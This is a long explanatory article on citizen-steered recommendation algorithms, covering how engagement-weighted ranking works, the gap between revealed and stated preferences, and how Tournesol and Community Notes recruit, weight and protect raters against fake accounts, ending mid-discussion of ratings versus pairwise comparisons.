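# Citizen-steered recommendation algorithms and what they teach about aligning AI with public values

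## What recommenders optimise and what it means for citizens to steer them

A recommender system, or recommender, is software that picks which items from a very large pool each user sees, and in what order. Recommenders arrange the Facebook and Instagram feeds, the "For You" timeline on X (formerly Twitter), Google News and the YouTube homepage. *Tournesol* (Hoang, Faucon and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate that recommendations accounted for 70% of the billion hours people spent watching YouTube each day in 2019.

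The company that owns a platform normally decides what its recommender should optimise. In a citizen-steered system, members of the public rate content, and software combines their ratings to help determine what other people see. "Citizen" here means anyone who takes part, regardless of legal status. The two best-documented projects are Tournesol, a volunteer platform that scores YouTube videos, and Community Notes, which attaches crowd-rated context to posts on X.

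### How a recommender ranks

The large platforms keep most of their code private, but their systems resemble one another. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) pieces together the common design from company blog posts, papers by platform staff, journalism and leaked documents, and the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) lists the same four stages. Moderation filters first remove items that break the platform's rules. Candidate generation then cuts the remaining pool, which can run to billions of items, to around 500. It uses simple methods because analysing billions of items for every visit would take too much computing power. Ranking gives each candidate a score and sorts by it. Re-ranking then adjusts the order slightly, for instance so that one account does not fill the screen.

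Most of the judgment sits in the ranking stage. Machine-learning models trained on past behaviour estimate how likely this particular user is to like the item, comment on it, share it and so on. The trade's word for all such behaviour is engagement: clicks, watch time, likes, shares and other observed actions that serve as signals for ranking. The recommender multiplies each estimated probability by a weight and adds up the results:

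score = w(like) × P(like) + w(comment) × P(comment) + w(share) × P(share) + …

An invented case shows how much hangs on the weights. Suppose three videos remain to be ordered for one viewer.

| Video | P(like) | P(comment) | P(share) | Score if like = 1, comment = 10, share = 5 | Score if like = 1, comment = 1, share = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two politicians shouting | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 1.15 | 0.35 |
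| Kitten compilation | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| How mortgages work | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

The shouting match ranks first and the mortgage video last when a comment earns ten points, but the order reverses when a share earns the ten points instead. The viewer and the predictions are the same in both columns. Even if the predictions were perfectly accurate, the data couldn't determine whether a comment should count for as much as ten likes or one. Somebody has to choose the weights, and giving every signal the same weight would also be a choice. Li and Gao (2026) make the same distinction in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, their study of X's published code. They describe estimating reactions as a forecasting task and deciding what each reaction is worth as a judgment by the platform.

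X has changed its ranking weights considerably. In the code it released in 2023, a reply counted 13.5, a repost 1 and a like 0.5. The weights it published in August 2026 reduced the reply to 5. They also added about 20 points for copying a post's link and subtracted 234 for reporting the post, according to Social Media Today. Each weight is multiplied by the probability of the action, so the penalty for a report is less drastic than it looks. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a report lowers a post's score by 0.234, about as much as a 47% chance of a like raises it. The August weights are no longer current. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user named Mick reads later code releases as putting a like at 0.708 and steadily increasing the penalty for "not interested".

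Engineers do not always set such weights by hand. *Baseline and Incremental* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Instagram uses an automated search to tune them in live experiments, with the aim of raising a few top-level metrics. Someone still has to make a value judgment in picking those metrics. For Meta's apps, Chen and colleagues name sessions and daily active users as the core measures of visiting and retention. They also show that the terms of the sum can mix different things. Instagram's prediction that a viewer will like a post has a rank correlation of 0.69 with how often that viewer has liked posts in the past, so much of the prediction reflects the viewer's habits rather than the post. Designers therefore also have to decide whether to reward a post for the predicted like itself or for how far the prediction exceeds what the viewer's habits would suggest. Chen and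 colleagues argue for counting both, each with its own weight.

How the formula combines its predictions also matters. If it simply adds them up, many predicted likes can make up for a lack of predicted replies. Li and Gao rebuilt X's 2023 ranking in a simulation and found that changing the weights did little to narrow the gap in exposure between low- and high-credibility sources, and sometimes widened it. Holding a post back until the model predicted replies or quotes narrowed the gap substantially. The live platform may behave differently, but the result suggests that control over the weights alone may have less effect than it appears to.

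No real platform ranks on engagement alone. Thorburn and colleagues describe extra terms that lower the scores of suspected spam or low-quality news, and some weights are negative. But engagement still makes up most of the score, so it matters how well engagement matches what people want.

### What people do and what they say they want

Researchers distinguish revealed preferences, which are inferred from people's behaviour, from stated preferences, which people express when asked. Ranking by engagement relies on revealed preferences. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue that behaviour can mislead even a well-meaning company. In their example, a party guest empties a bowl of potato chips. A host who wants to please the guest might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping someone would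 take it away. The same inference might have been right if the bowl had held salad.

Their mathematical model gives the user an impulsive self and a reflective self. After each item, the impulsive self carries the user straight to the next with probability p. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay. After each item there is also some chance that the reflective self has had enough and gains nothing from more items. If the impulsive self never acted, longer sessions would mean happier users, and a platform could safely optimise for session length. When it does act, the user can keep scrolling through items after the reflective self has had enough. In the basic model, the average number of these unwanted items is p/(1 − p), which is one when p is 0.5 and nine when p is 0.9. The platform therefore cannot tell from a longer session whether the content got better or only harder to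 stop scrolling through.

The model also accounts for people who use an app heavily and then delete it. The reflective self decides whether to open the app, taking into account the time the impulsive self will waste. As p rises, engagement climbs until the expected value of a visit turns negative, and then the user stops opening the app. A platform that tracks only engagement would see steady success until that point.

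Evidence from users is consistent with this, though some of it is limited. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) draws on interviews with 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. The researchers had screened out four people who showed no such gap, so the study can't be used to estimate how common it is. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) covers a larger sample of 715 X users and reports that the feed was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with their stated values.

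Stated preferences also have faults. People asked about their media diet may give the respectable answer, a tendency survey researchers call social desirability bias. Kim and colleagues tried to avoid this by having participants build a news feed for an imaginary person instead of defending their own habits. Answering questions also takes effort, and no user will answer a survey about each post, whereas every visit produces behavioural data with no extra effort from the user. A platform could reasonably keep engagement as one source of information, but problems start when it makes engagement the target.

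That trouble is a case of the value alignment problem, which is the problem of making an AI system pursue what the people affected by it want on reflection, rather than a poor stand-in. *What are you optimizing for?* (2021) applies the idea to recommenders and counts users, system designers and society as a whole among those whose goals matter. Engagement is the stand-in here. Better engineering does not close the gap by itself, because a recommender can get better at keeping people watching without getting better at giving them what they want on reflection.

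Asking each user what they would like to see cannot settle conflicts between that user's wishes and the interests of society. Even after calm reflection, someone may want a feed full of false health advice, which may also harm their family and neighbours.

### Whose feed a user can change

Platforms and researchers have tried several ways of giving people more say, but much of what is called user control, however well it works, changes only the user's own feed. YouTube offers buttons such as "dislike" and "Don't recommend channel". Mozilla, the foundation behind the Firefox browser, studied these controls with data from volunteers and found that neither button reliably stopped unwanted recommendations. Newer tools go further. MySky, presented in September 2026 in DiResta and Kramer's *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (2026), lets users of the social network Bluesky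 inspect and change how their own feed is ranked. In the experiment reported in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants chose the values they wanted their feed to reflect, and the resulting order had no correlation with the engagement-based ranking.

A company or public body can consult people through a panel, a survey or design workshops and use the results, but it usually asks them for less. *Recommending With, Not For* (Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues, 2025) says that designers normally set the goals and users only evaluate the product, often without knowing it, through live experiments on their behaviour. The paper argues that users, creators and others should become full co-designers. A consultation can shape a recommender's general aims, but a single round ends before most of the items the system will rank exist, and the designers still have to turn its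 conclusions into weights.

Citizen steering here means that many people's ratings of individual items jointly and continually change what others see. Contributors, the people who submit those ratings, judge one item at a time and do not need to agree on a theory of good content or read any code. The system keeps taking in their ratings as new items appear.

Some familiar practices come close. Likes on an ordinary platform also affect what strangers see, because the prediction models learn from them. But a person who taps "like" is reacting to a post, and the company decides how that reaction counts, whereas a contributor deliberately judges what deserves to reach other people. Reddit, a discussion site where votes move posts up and down, is closer. However, its scores are visible, and VentureBeat describes research in which a single extra upvote on a comment led to a run of further upvotes.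 Tournesol contributors cannot see how others voted while they compare videos.

When X published its ranking weights in August 2026, its vice president of product, Keith Coleman, invited outsiders to propose changes to the software. He did so in a TechCrunch interview excerpted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. X's engineers decide which proposals to accept, and the invitation gives ordinary users no vote on any post.

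### Tournesol and Community Notes

Tournesol grew out of discussions about the safety of large-scale algorithms at EPFL, the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne. Lê-Nguyên Hoang, an EPFL scientist who also makes science videos for YouTube, built the platform with a few friends in their spare time, and in April 2021 they set up a non-profit association to support it. A contributor picks two videos and moves a slider to show which should be recommended more widely, and by how much. Software turns these comparisons into a score for each video, which Tournesol uses for its own recommendations without changing YouTube's ranking. A revised version of *Solidago* (2022), which describes the scoring software Tournesol has used since September 2023, reports that more than 10,000 active users had made over 190,000 comparisons covering some 35,000 videos. Hoang and colleagues hope the data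 could become a foundation for any safe and ethical large-scale algorithm.

Twitter launched Community Notes in the United States in January 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch. Coleman, then a vice president of product at Twitter, announced the pilot. The company gave it its present name in late 2022, after Elon Musk bought the platform. Meta began testing a version on its apps in 2025. Contributors write short notes that add context to posts they consider misleading, and other contributors rate whether each note is helpful. A note becomes visible to everyone only when raters who usually disagree with one another agree that it is helpful.

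Those ratings govern only the label on a post. Contributors do not rank posts against each other, and the platform's own formula still orders the timeline. Community Notes is therefore a partial case of citizen steering, though it operates inside a major platform. Tournesol covers a full ranking but has to attract its own users.

Both projects depend on aggregation, the step that turns many people's separate judgments into one collective result. No method of aggregation is neutral, because its designers must decide how much each person counts and what to do when people disagree. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can meet even a short list of reasonable conditions at once. According to VentureBeat, Tournesol's developers were exploring early on how to give experts more influence over some videos and how to raise the influence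 of under-represented groups to match that of dominant ones such as white men. These two adjustments conflict when most of the recognised experts on a subject come from a dominant group.

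## Who takes part and how much each voice counts

Every aggregation method starts from the judgments of the people who took part. A project can let anyone volunteer, draw a sample from the population, or list the groups with a stake in the decision and invite people from each. Tournesol and Community Notes rely on volunteers, who supply ratings continuously at little cost. But the projects have little control over who does the rating, and they need a way to tell real people from fake accounts.

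### Volunteers

By September 2024, Tournesol's 10,000 users had made 190,000 comparisons, or roughly 19 per user. Each comparison involves two videos, so each of the platform's 35,000 videos had appeared in about 11 comparisons on average.

Few users are close to that average. In May 2021, Hoang and colleagues found that a few contributors had supplied most of the ratings and the majority had supplied very few. No later analysis appears to be public. On *Tournesol (English)*, a page of Lemmy's Tournesol community, which users run without the association's involvement, one highly active user reports making about 500 comparisons of some 200 videos, around half of which nobody else had compared. Tournesol's software limits how far one contributor can move a video's score, but contributors can rate as many videos as they like.

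Tournesol's growth seems to have slowed. In August 2023 Hoang and colleagues counted over 7,000 contributors, 27,000 videos and 137,000 comparisons, with more than 2,000 new comparisons arriving each week. Over the next thirteen months the number of comparisons rose by around 53,000, or about 950 a week. Figures for 2026 are scarce. Tournesol's page in the Firefox add-on store showed 1,707 users of its browser extension in May 2026, while an Italian copy of the page, apparently older, showed 1,916. These figures are poor measures of participation, because the extension also works for people without an account and the count leaves out Chrome, but they give no sign of growth. In VentureBeat's *Researchers turn to crowdsourcing for better YouTube recommendations*, Hoang said the shortage of data was by far the project's main limitation.

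Tournesol recommends videos in English, French and German. The Lemmy page gives an undated count of 11,683 English-language videos. If that count is from about the same time as the total of 35,000, about a third of the videos are in English. French probably accounts for much of the rest, since the project began in French-speaking Switzerland and Hoang's YouTube channel is in French. According to the weekly posts on Lemmy's Tournesol community, between 6 and 29 newly published English videos received their first comparisons each week. In some of those weeks, none of the new videos had enough comparisons for Tournesol to recommend it.

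Very little is public about Tournesol's contributors. The platform asks them for demographic data, degrees and areas of expertise, but it does not appear to have published a breakdown by age, sex, country or education, or anything on their politics. In 2021, Hoang and colleagues predicted that young, technology-minded men would be over-represented, as in many other online projects. Testing that prediction would mean relying on the contributors who chose to provide their data.

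Ratings from an unrepresentative group can produce poor recommendations for the people it underrepresents, even if every rating is sincere. VentureBeat describes a 2020 study of a popular film-ratings dataset to which men had contributed more ratings than women. A recommender trained on it made suggestions that were less relevant for women. Volunteers also choose what to rate. Tournesol's early contributors mostly compared videos they already thought worth recommending, so the data contained little information about which videos to demote.

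Community Notes and its imitators have more participants. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites company figures of more than 80,000 contributors to TikTok's version by July 2025, and about 70,000 contributors and 15,000 notes for Meta's version since March of that year. If each note has one author, at least about 55,000 of Meta's contributors had not written any. Most people in such a system do no more than rate notes written by a minority.

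Many note writers soon leave. Of the people who wrote their first note on X in early 2023, 63% were still active six months later, compared with 44% of those who started in late 2024. Truong and colleagues report that contributors are less likely to continue if their notes never appear in public, and X published only 8.3% of the notes submitted between January 2021 and January 2025. A strict standard for publication therefore also affects who stays. Truong and colleagues also cite evidence that many contributors want to correct their ideological opponents, which would attract committed partisans more than people with mild views.

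Tournesol has published no comparable drop-out rate. Hoang and colleagues accept that comparing two videos takes more thought than tapping a button and probably drives away some contributors. They think the extra thought may improve the judgments, citing research in which more deliberate choices were less biased against people outside the user's own group. Losing contributors may be worthwhile for the quality of each rating, but it also leaves a smaller and probably more dedicated group, which is unlikely to be more typical of the public.

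### Recruited samples

A survey organiser can at least partly avoid self-selection by choosing whom to ask. In *Civic Ground Truth in News Recommenders* (2025), James Meese and Kyle Herbertson of RMIT University in Melbourne propose a system in which a nationally representative panel of Australians judges how important individual news stories are to society. They call these judgments "civic ground truth", but accept that public opinion shifts and that the phrase suggests more stability than the data will have.

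The design has four steps:

1. The researchers collect every article that News.com.au, one of Australia's most visited news sites, publishes in a month. They keep only what any reader can see, such as the headline, picture, author and date.
2. Software describes each headline by measurable features. It estimates the prominence of the people and organisations named from their Wikipedia page views, scores how emotional the wording is, and measures how unusual the combination of words is.
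3. A clustering program sorts the articles into groups with similar features, and the researchers draw a sample from every group. Each respondent receives a random selection and rates each story for personal interest, for public interest and for several components of public value.
4. A statistical model learns how the ratings relate to the features and to the respondents' civic attitudes. It then estimates scores for articles that nobody on the panel has seen.

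The fourth step addresses the main weakness of using a survey to steer a recommender, which is that news keeps arriving after the survey ends. It also introduces a new risk, because even if the panel is representative, most of the scores that reach a feed would be predictions from headlines, which reveal little about how careful the reporting is. Meese and Herbertson note that their prominence measure favours celebrities and popular culture.

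The survey had not yet run when the researchers published the design, so there is no response rate or drop-out to report. They had not fixed the number of articles per respondent and gave no sample size. They expect some respondents to have little interest in civic life or mainstream news, and others to give the answers that sound responsible. The public also decides less than the method's name implies, because the researchers supply a description of the public interest and the dimensions on which people rate articles. They acknowledge that the labelling is not wholly bottom-up.

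The Dutch public broadcaster NPO already uses a system that falls between a survey and a volunteer platform. Each day it polls thousands of audience members through a mobile app about the public value of programmes they have watched, and its recommender uses the results as one of its weights. The judgments are recent and come from people who know the programme. But only viewers can rate a programme, and people who chose to watch it probably think better of it than people who avoided it. Meese and Herbertson want a representative panel partly for this reason.

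Facebook tried a survey on a much larger platform. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, announced that the company would ask users which news sources they knew and trusted, and would use the answers when ranking the News Feed. In the questionnaire that BuzzFeed News published, Facebook asked two questions: whether the respondent recognised a website, and how much they trusted it, on a five-step scale from "entirely" to "not at all". Facebook described the respondents as a diverse and representative sample of its American users. It did not say in the announcement how many there were, and a sample of Facebook users would leave out Americans who did not use Facebook.

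Zuckerberg said the measure would be the share of people familiar with a source who trusted it. Suppose 8,000 of 10,000 respondents know a national newspaper and 4,000 of them trust it, while 300 know a small partisan site and 240 of them trust it. The newspaper scores 0.5 and the site 0.8. Dividing by familiarity means a good local paper doesn't lose points just because few people know it. But it can also reduce a representative sample of 10,000 to an unrepresentative group of 300, many of them fans. Zuckerberg said he wanted to find sources that even people outside their regular audience trusted, and the ratio does this only if enough sceptics have heard of the source.

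Facebook asked about publishers instead of stories, which let it apply one round of answers to everything a publisher produced afterwards. The drawback is that a careful investigation and a careless one from the same newsroom receive the same credit.

### Stakeholders named in advance

Some decisions affect few enough groups that they can all be listed. WeBuildAI, which Min Kyung Lee and colleagues described in 2019, dealt with a food-donation service in Pittsburgh. The service had to decide which organisation should receive each donation, and often had to weigh need against travelling distance. The researchers invited people from four groups: donors, volunteer drivers, recipient organisations and the service's own staff.

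Each participant chose the recipient they preferred in example cases. As Hoang and colleagues describe it, machine learning then built a model of each person's preferences, which became that person's "algorithmic representative". When a new donation came in, the representatives voted. A participant's views could therefore count in thousands of later decisions without further effort. Other researchers have proposed similar schemes for allocating kidneys and for the dilemmas of self-driving cars.

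Lee and colleagues asked participants to divide the voting power among the groups instead of assuming that each should count equally. Participants gave the largest share to the service's staff and the smallest to donors. Few systems let participants decide the weights, though here the researchers had first decided whom to invite. The group was also small enough to interview individually. Hoang and colleagues cite those interviews as a model for their own work because participants reported that the process had improved their moral judgment and increased their trust in the result. Participants may have been inclined to say so after spending hours with the researchers. Their answers are also little evidence of whether clients, drivers or donors who did not take part trusted the result.

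Restricting participation to a short list of invited people excludes fake accounts completely. Such a list would be hard to draw up for YouTube, where the stakeholders include nearly everyone who watches videos and many people who do not. Tournesol borrowed the idea of learning from comparisons but dropped the closed membership. Its designers call it "permissionless", meaning anyone can open an account, so the software has to calculate afterwards how much weight each account should get.

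### How Tournesol decides whom to trust

In a Sybil attack, one person runs many fake accounts to gain extra votes. To defend against this, Tournesol first gives each account a trust score between 0 and 1 that reflects how confident the platform is that the account belongs to a real person with no other account. The score does not depend on whether the person has good taste in videos.

Tournesol first checks the contributor's email address. Its managers keep a public list of trusted domains (the domain is the part of an address after the @ sign). A domain qualifies if it seems unlikely that anyone could create large numbers of fake accounts with it. The list includes epfl.ch, the World Health Organization's who.int and Reporters Without Borders' rsf.org. When such an organisation gives an employee or student an address, it indirectly confirms that the person exists. Gmail and Proton addresses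 do not qualify because anyone can open several, and personal domains do not qualify because their owners could create unlimited addresses. In the August 2023 version, a confirmed address on a trusted domain gave an account a starting trust, or pretrust, of 0.8. The 2024 revision raised this to 1. Every other account starts at 0.

Contributors can then vouch for one another. A vouch is a statement that another account belongs to a human who uses only one active Tournesol account. The software that turns vouches into trust is called LipschiTrust, and for a contributor m it solves this equation:

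trust(m) = min{ 1, pretrust(m) + 0.8 × Σ trust(n) / (k(n) + 5) }

The sum runs over every contributor n who has vouched for m, and k(n) is the number of people n has vouched for. The 0.8 in front of the sum is the decay, which means trust loses a fifth of its value each time it passes from one person to another. The 5 is the "sink", which represents five imaginary people whom everyone automatically vouches for and who absorb part of each voucher's trust. The minimum caps each account's trust at 1.

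If a contributor with full trust vouches for one friend with a Gmail address, the friend receives 0.8 × 1/(1 + 5), or about 0.13. If the contributor then vouches for others, the amounts change as follows.

| People vouched for | Trust each one receives | Total passed on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.133 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.114 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.080 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.053 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.008 | 0.76 |

The sink is why the values at the top of the table change slowly. A second vouch lowers what the first friend receives by only about 0.02. Without the sink, the first friend would receive 0.8 and a second vouch would cut that to 0.4, so people would have a reason not to vouch for newcomers.

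The friend with 0.13 can vouch too, but each vouch adds only 0.8 × 0.133/6, or about 0.018. Someone with no trusted address needs vouches from six fully trusted people, none of whom has vouched for anyone else, to reach the 0.8 that a university student received automatically in 2023. Eight such vouches are needed to match the starting trust of 1 in the 2024 revision.

Hoang and colleagues based LipschiTrust on EigenTrust, an older algorithm for file-sharing networks that resembles Google's PageRank. They explain it with an imaginary walker who starts at a randomly chosen contributor with a trusted address and follows vouches from person to person. At each step, the walker has a one-in-five chance of starting again. The accounts visited most often earn the most trust. In EigenTrust, a well-connected account can collect a very large share of the visits and then pass on a great deal of influence.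 LipschiTrust turns the walker away from accounts that have already reached the trust cap of 1.

The cap and the decay together limit the damage a dishonest contributor can do by vouching for others. Hoang and colleagues prove that a contributor's vouches can change the trust of all accounts combined by at most 0.8/(1 − 0.8) = 4 times that contributor's own trust. The first round of vouches passes on at most 0.8 of the contributor's trust, the next at most 0.8 of that, and the series 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + … adds up to 4. This kind of guarantee is called Lipschitz resilience, which means that a voter can move the result by no more than a fixed multiple of their voting right.

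Four is the worst case, and the sink means that reaching it takes a lot of work. Suppose a fully trusted contributor creates 20 fake accounts, vouches for all of them and has each one vouch for the other 19. Solving the equation gives the fakes a combined trust of about 1.7. With 100 fakes, the figure is about 3.2. The work keeps growing as the attacker adds accounts, but the gain in trust levels off.

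The theorem takes the list of trusted addresses as given. A corrupted domain is a much bigger problem than a corrupted voucher, because someone who took over a trusted university's mail server could create 100 addresses, each starting at 0.8 or more without any vouches. In the 2021 white paper, Hoang and colleagues gave the risk of hacking as a reason for leaving small personal domains off the list, but that risk applies to large organisations too.

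### From trust to votes

Tournesol gives each contributor a voting right on each video, which is the weight their judgment carries there. It keeps this separate from their trust score because most newcomers would have no influence if trust scores were used directly as votes. People with little or no trust get a limited share. According to *Solidago*, the software raises everyone below a minimum voting right to that minimum, which it sets so that the extra votes on a video total no more than 2 plus a tenth of the combined trust of its raters. No account gets more than one vote.

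If a video's trusted raters have a combined trust of 10, unverified accounts can share at most 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 3 votes. With 30 unverified accounts, each gets a tenth of a vote, and with 300, each gets a hundredth. An attacker who adds 270 fake accounts to 30 honest unverified ones still cannot outvote the trusted raters. However, the attacker gets nine-tenths of the shared votes, and the honest unverified accounts' combined vote falls from 3 to 0.3.

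How much protection it gives depends on how many trusted people have rated the video.

| Combined trust of the trusted raters | Most that unverified accounts can share | Their largest possible share of all votes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 100% |
| 1 | 2.1 | 68% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 33% |
| 10 | 3.0 | 23% |
| 100 | 12.0 | 11% |

Unverified accounts can hold a majority of the voting weight on a video until the trusted raters' combined trust passes about 2.2. Many Tournesol videos are probably near that point. The average video has appeared in about 11 comparisons, and on videos featured by Lemmy's Tournesol community, each contributor had typically made around three comparisons involving that video. At that rate, the average video would have three or four raters, not all of them trusted. One featured video ranked third among the month's English videos with seven comparisons by four people. Later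 steps in the scoring hold back videos with little support, so a few fake accounts cannot simply get a video recommended, but the formula works better when a video has many raters.

Privacy also affects a contributor's voting right. People can mark their rating of a video as public or private, and a comparison enters the public dataset only if the contributor marked both videos public. A private rating carries half the weight of a public one. Hoang and colleagues offer private ratings because a public one could expose someone to retaliation, for example if they recommend a video that criticises their government, employer or colleague. They also consider private ratings a security weakness, because outsiders cannot check them for manipulation. Halving the weight is a compromise between these concerns, but it reduces the influence of the people with most to fear from speaking openly. Their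 privacy is also incomplete, because as of August 2023 Tournesol did not provide differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that published results reveal almost nothing about any one person's data.

### How Community Notes admits raters and writers

X uses other means to check that each contributor is a separate person. According to its public guide in 2025, a Community Notes contributor needed an account at least six months old, no recent violations of X's rules, and a verified phone number that came from a trusted carrier and did not already belong to another contributor. An applicant who meets these conditions gets in without an employer, university or friend vouching for them, which makes Community Notes more open than Tournesol to someone with a Gmail address and no contacts. However, an attacker with money can buy more phone numbers and old accounts.

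New contributors can rate notes but cannot write them until they have five points. They earn points when their rating of a note matches the status it eventually receives and lose points when it does not. Writers lose the ability to write if other contributors repeatedly find their notes unhelpful, and they must earn it back by rating. In July 2025, X announced a pilot that let AI programs write notes but left the rating to people.

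The same principle governs how much a rater counts. Truong and colleagues describe a "helpfulness filter" that removes raters whose judgments consistently disagree with the final decisions on notes. Tournesol's trust score has no equivalent. A contributor who holds the opposite opinion from everyone else on every video keeps full trust, provided they are one person with one account.

X's approach makes it harder for a careless or malicious rater to do lasting damage, and it gives newcomers some practice before they write. But it also rewards people for predicting the outcome, so a contributor who wants to write notes does best by rating the ones whose outcome looks obvious. An honest dissenter's ratings can also look much like a vandal's. Judging raters against the final decisions is reasonable only as long as most raters are honest. In simulations by Truong and colleagues, a large enough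 minority of bad raters shifted the consensus until the filter no longer detected them.

### Institutional bias and fake accounts

Tournesol's trusted email domains favour people who work or study at organisations that issue email addresses. These people are more likely than the general public to have a degree and an office job. Hoang and colleagues conceded in 2021 that the domain requirement shut out most potential contributors, and they introduced vouching to let more of them in.

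Vouching extends trust to more people but doesn't change where trust comes from. Suppose ten thousand farmers join with Gmail addresses and all vouch for one another. Each starts with a trust of 0 and has none to pass on, so the group's total stays at 0. If one fully trusted outsider vouches for one of the farmers, the group gains 0.13. The farmers' combined trust then cannot exceed 0.67, however they vouch for one another. On a video whose trusted raters have a combined trust of 10, the ten thousand farmers would share about three votes, fewer than four students with university addresses and a couple of vouches each would have.

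The defence of this outcome is that the software cannot distinguish real farmers from fake accounts. One person with ten thousand fake accounts could produce the same pattern of vouches, so any rule that gave the farmers ten thousand votes would give that person the same number. The threat is realistic, given that Facebook removed 6 billion fake accounts in one year, according to the white paper.

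Other ways of limiting fake accounts also have drawbacks. Cryptocurrencies require participants to use computing power, set aside storage or lock up money. Hoang and colleagues reject these methods as unfair because the rich could buy more influence. They prefer proof of personhood, a credential that each human being can obtain only once, but it has proved hard to provide at scale. X's phone number requirement avoids the bias towards institutions but raises the risk that one determined person will hold several accounts.

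Some barrier is clearly needed, but that does not justify this particular list of domains. A domain qualifies because its owner controls who gets an address, and a trade union, a farmers' association or a town library could do that as well as a university. The skew therefore depends partly on which organisations Tournesol's administrators have thought to add. For now, a few administrators maintain the list by hand, which gives them a power over the electorate that no contributor has over a video. Hoang and colleagues leave to future work how contributors might govern the list together.

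Even if a platform kept out every fake account, its contributors would still be volunteers, and some groups could be under-represented. Hoang and colleagues have considered giving such groups more influence, much as pollsters reweight a survey. Pollsters usually have no reason to suspect that respondents are lying about their age or sex to gain influence, but on an open platform, this would reward anyone who falsely claimed to belong to an under-represented group. Tournesol's designers have suggested that future vouches could confirm a person's degree or expertise, but as of August 2023 contributors could vouch only that someone was human and had one active account.

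## What people are asked and how one person's answers become scores

The meaning of a contributor's judgment depends on the question they answered. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) lists three ways to ask people directly about items: they can rate one item, choose from several, or put several in order. Community Notes asks for ratings, which suit a yes-or-no decision on each note. Tournesol has to order thousands of videos, and the top of that order matters most, so it suits Tournesol to ask people to choose between videos.

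### The questions

Contributors to Community Notes rate a note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful (*From Birdwatch to Community Notes*, 2026). The software stores these answers as 1, 0.5 and 0 (*Community Notes by X*, an online explainer). "Somewhat helpful" therefore counts as 0.5 whether the rater thought the note was nearly perfect or barely worth reading.

Tournesol contributors compare pairs of videos they have watched. The browser extension adds buttons below each YouTube video, and one click opens the comparison screen. The main question is which of the two videos Tournesol should recommend more widely. Contributors answer with a slider, which had a scale from 0 to 100 in 2021 and now has 21 positions, from 10 in favour of one video through 0 to 10 in favour of the other. The middle position means the two deserve about the same score.

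Contributors can also compare the videos on nine optional criteria, which Hoang and colleagues defined in 2021.

| Criterion | What a high score should mean |
|---|---|
| Reliable and not misleading | Nearly all viewers end up with a more accurate picture of the world, despite their biases |
| Important and actionable | The video covers something with major consequences and what people can do about it |
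| Engaging and thought-provoking | It attracts a large audience and makes viewers curious or leads them to question their beliefs |
| Encourages better habits | It motivates viewers to improve themselves |
| Clear and pedagogical | Viewers can understand everything that leads to the conclusion |
| Layman-friendly | A very large audience can follow it |
| Diversity and inclusion | It celebrates diversity and appeals to minority groups |
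| Resilience to backfiring risks | Tournesol can safely recommend it to all sorts of viewers, with little risk of misunderstanding |
| Entertaining and relaxing | It entertains and relaxes viewers |

Tournesol shows only the main question by default, because its designers worried about overwhelming newcomers. Contributors can skip any criterion, and in the 2021 version they could state their confidence in each answer on a scale from 0 to 3. Hoang and colleagues expected most contributors to go by the name of each criterion rather than read its definition. This probably works better for "layman-friendly" than for "resilience to backfiring risks". *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) cites research showing that even small differences in the wording of a question can influence the answer.

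In the 2021 data, most criteria correlated only weakly with one another, so the extra questions added information. But "reliable", "clear" and "resilience to backfiring risks" overlapped considerably, as did "important" and "encourages better habits". These qualities may actually go together. For example, viewers are less likely to misunderstand a clear video. There may also be a halo effect, where people who like a video give it high marks for everything. The correlations alone can't separate these explanations.

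Users can set how much each criterion counts in their own recommendations, and Tournesol ranks videos by the weighted sum. Hoang and colleagues doubt that a simple sum is the right way to work out what everyone should see. They point out that a reasonably reliable video is much better than a misleading one, but an extremely reliable video is not much better than a reasonably reliable one. A weighted sum counts both improvements equally if the reliability scores differ by the same amount.

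### Comparisons or ratings

Although star ratings would be quicker to collect, Hoang and colleagues rejected rating scales because they expected people to overuse the extremes and to mean different things by the same number. If very rigorous viewers review a mathematics video and less demanding viewers review a video on another topic, the mathematics video could get the lower reliability score even if it is more accurate. An earlier machine learning paper, *Learning to Order Things* (2011), also recommends treating a person's film ratings as an ordering, which avoids assuming that a "7" means the same to every user.

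Ratings also tend to bunch at the top. If a viewer gives five stars to forty videos, those ratings can't determine which of the forty to show first. Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) give the example of climate videos in *The Benefits of Diversity*. Rating a climate denialist's video as harmful and an expert's as reliable is easy, but deciding which of two good explainers deserves more recommendations is harder and, they think, more instructive.

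Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues acknowledge that most published research comparing ratings with comparisons favours comparisons, even though they take more effort. Ratings are still far more common in practice. The researchers asked whether a system would work better if it collected both. Three of the five belong to the Tournesol association, so the question is practical for them.

Their method treats a rating as a comparison with an imaginary reference item. A favourable rating places the video above the reference, an unfavourable one places it below, and the software estimates where the reference lies. They then simulated a person judging 100 items with a fixed amount of effort. One comparison took as much effort as three ratings in some runs and eight in others. The simulated person rated items first, and the software used those ratings to choose pairs for comparison, favouring items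 that seemed good. A few items were far better than the rest, and the measure of accuracy gave much more weight to errors about the best items.

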